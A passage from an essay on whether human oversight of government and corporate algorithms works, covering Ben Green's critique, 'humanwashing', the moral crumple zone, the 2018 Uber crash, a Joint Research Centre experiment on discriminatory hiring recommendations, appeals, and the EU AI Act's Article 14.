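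The Wisconsin court did not require anyone to measure whether the warnings changed the sentences judges gave. A state could test this by giving judges the same written case with a high score, a low score or no score, and showing the warning to half of the judges. If the warning worked, the scores would have less effect on the sentences given by the judges who saw it.

### A safeguard that excuses the tool

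The fullest case against such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. He also claimed, as quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

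The first part of Green's argument would not be enough alone, because a supervisor who catches only some errors is still better than none, provided that they overrule few correct outputs. The harm comes when the promise of supervision makes a worse arrangement acceptable. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes in 6% of cases and a program in 10%. Nobody would let the program replace them. The agency may get approval if it promises that a caseworker will review every output, but if the reviewers catch only three in ten of the program's mistakes, the error rate is 7%, which is higher than when caseworkers made the decisions themselves.

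Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for making a system look safe with vague phrases such as "human in the loop". They give the example of a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that could have encouraged this. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies would have had a reason to give a human a role in name only.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, she argues, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

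The prosecution after a 2018 crash in Arizona fits this pattern, although it concerned a self-driving car rather than a decision support system. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Federal investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but said that Uber's failure to address its drivers' automation complacency contributed to the crash. The driver was partly to blame but could not redesign the job, and a company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours can expect that person's attention to lapse.

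Oversight rules can put a radiologist or caseworker in the same position. The law names them as responsible, while their employer sets the workload and the developer decides what they can see.

### Can supervisors stop a system from discriminating?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight meets one of EU law's main expectations. In its experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair.

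The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discriminatory outcomes. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, though their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that supervisors need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

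This result need not mean that the professionals were careless. Discrimination is often invisible in a single case, because an employer can have a good reason to reject any particular woman. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below a provider's own standard of 80%, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 40%, an investigator would need about 350 women and 350 men. A recruiter who sees 20 applicants has too few cases, but an employer that combines all its recruiters' cases may have enough.

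The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using individual supervisors to prevent discrimination. It is less informative about errors that are visible in a single case, such as a loan refused because the computer confused two people with the same name. In the experiment, changing the system also did more than relying on people to correct it.

### What a person can still do

Human oversight is easier to defend if the law requires less of it. People catch some mistakes, especially glaring ones, as Beck's workers did with apparent typing errors. Someone with the authority to stop a system can also limit the damage once a fault becomes obvious.

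A person can also hear appeals, which is a different job from monitoring a reliable machine. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, including 100 wrongful refusals and 900 correct refusals. A supervisor who checks every decision encounters a wrongful refusal once in 100 cases. If 60 of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 180 of those correctly refused, one appeal in four is justified. The reviewer therefore has good reason to stay alert, and the applicant can explain what the system got wrong.

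Appeals cannot protect people who do not know that something went wrong. If a program misses a woman's tumour, she has no reason to complain until she has symptoms. People also cannot easily challenge a score if they cannot find out what it was based on, as Loomis discovered.

There is also a moral case for holding a person responsible for the decision. A defendant can reasonably want a judge who listens and gives reasons, even if a program would predict reoffending more accurately. But holding someone responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise responsibility should fall mainly on the organisation that arranged the work.

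*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises Green's own remedy as a move from human to institutional oversight. Agencies could still use human oversight, but they would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

The AI Act could accommodate part of this, because Article 14 already requires effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could go further and require a test that measures what share of planted errors supervisors catch and what share of correct outputs they wrongly overrule. A provider could run the test before selling the system, but only the deployer could repeat it with its own staff under their normal workload, and the Act does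 not explicitly require deployers to do so.
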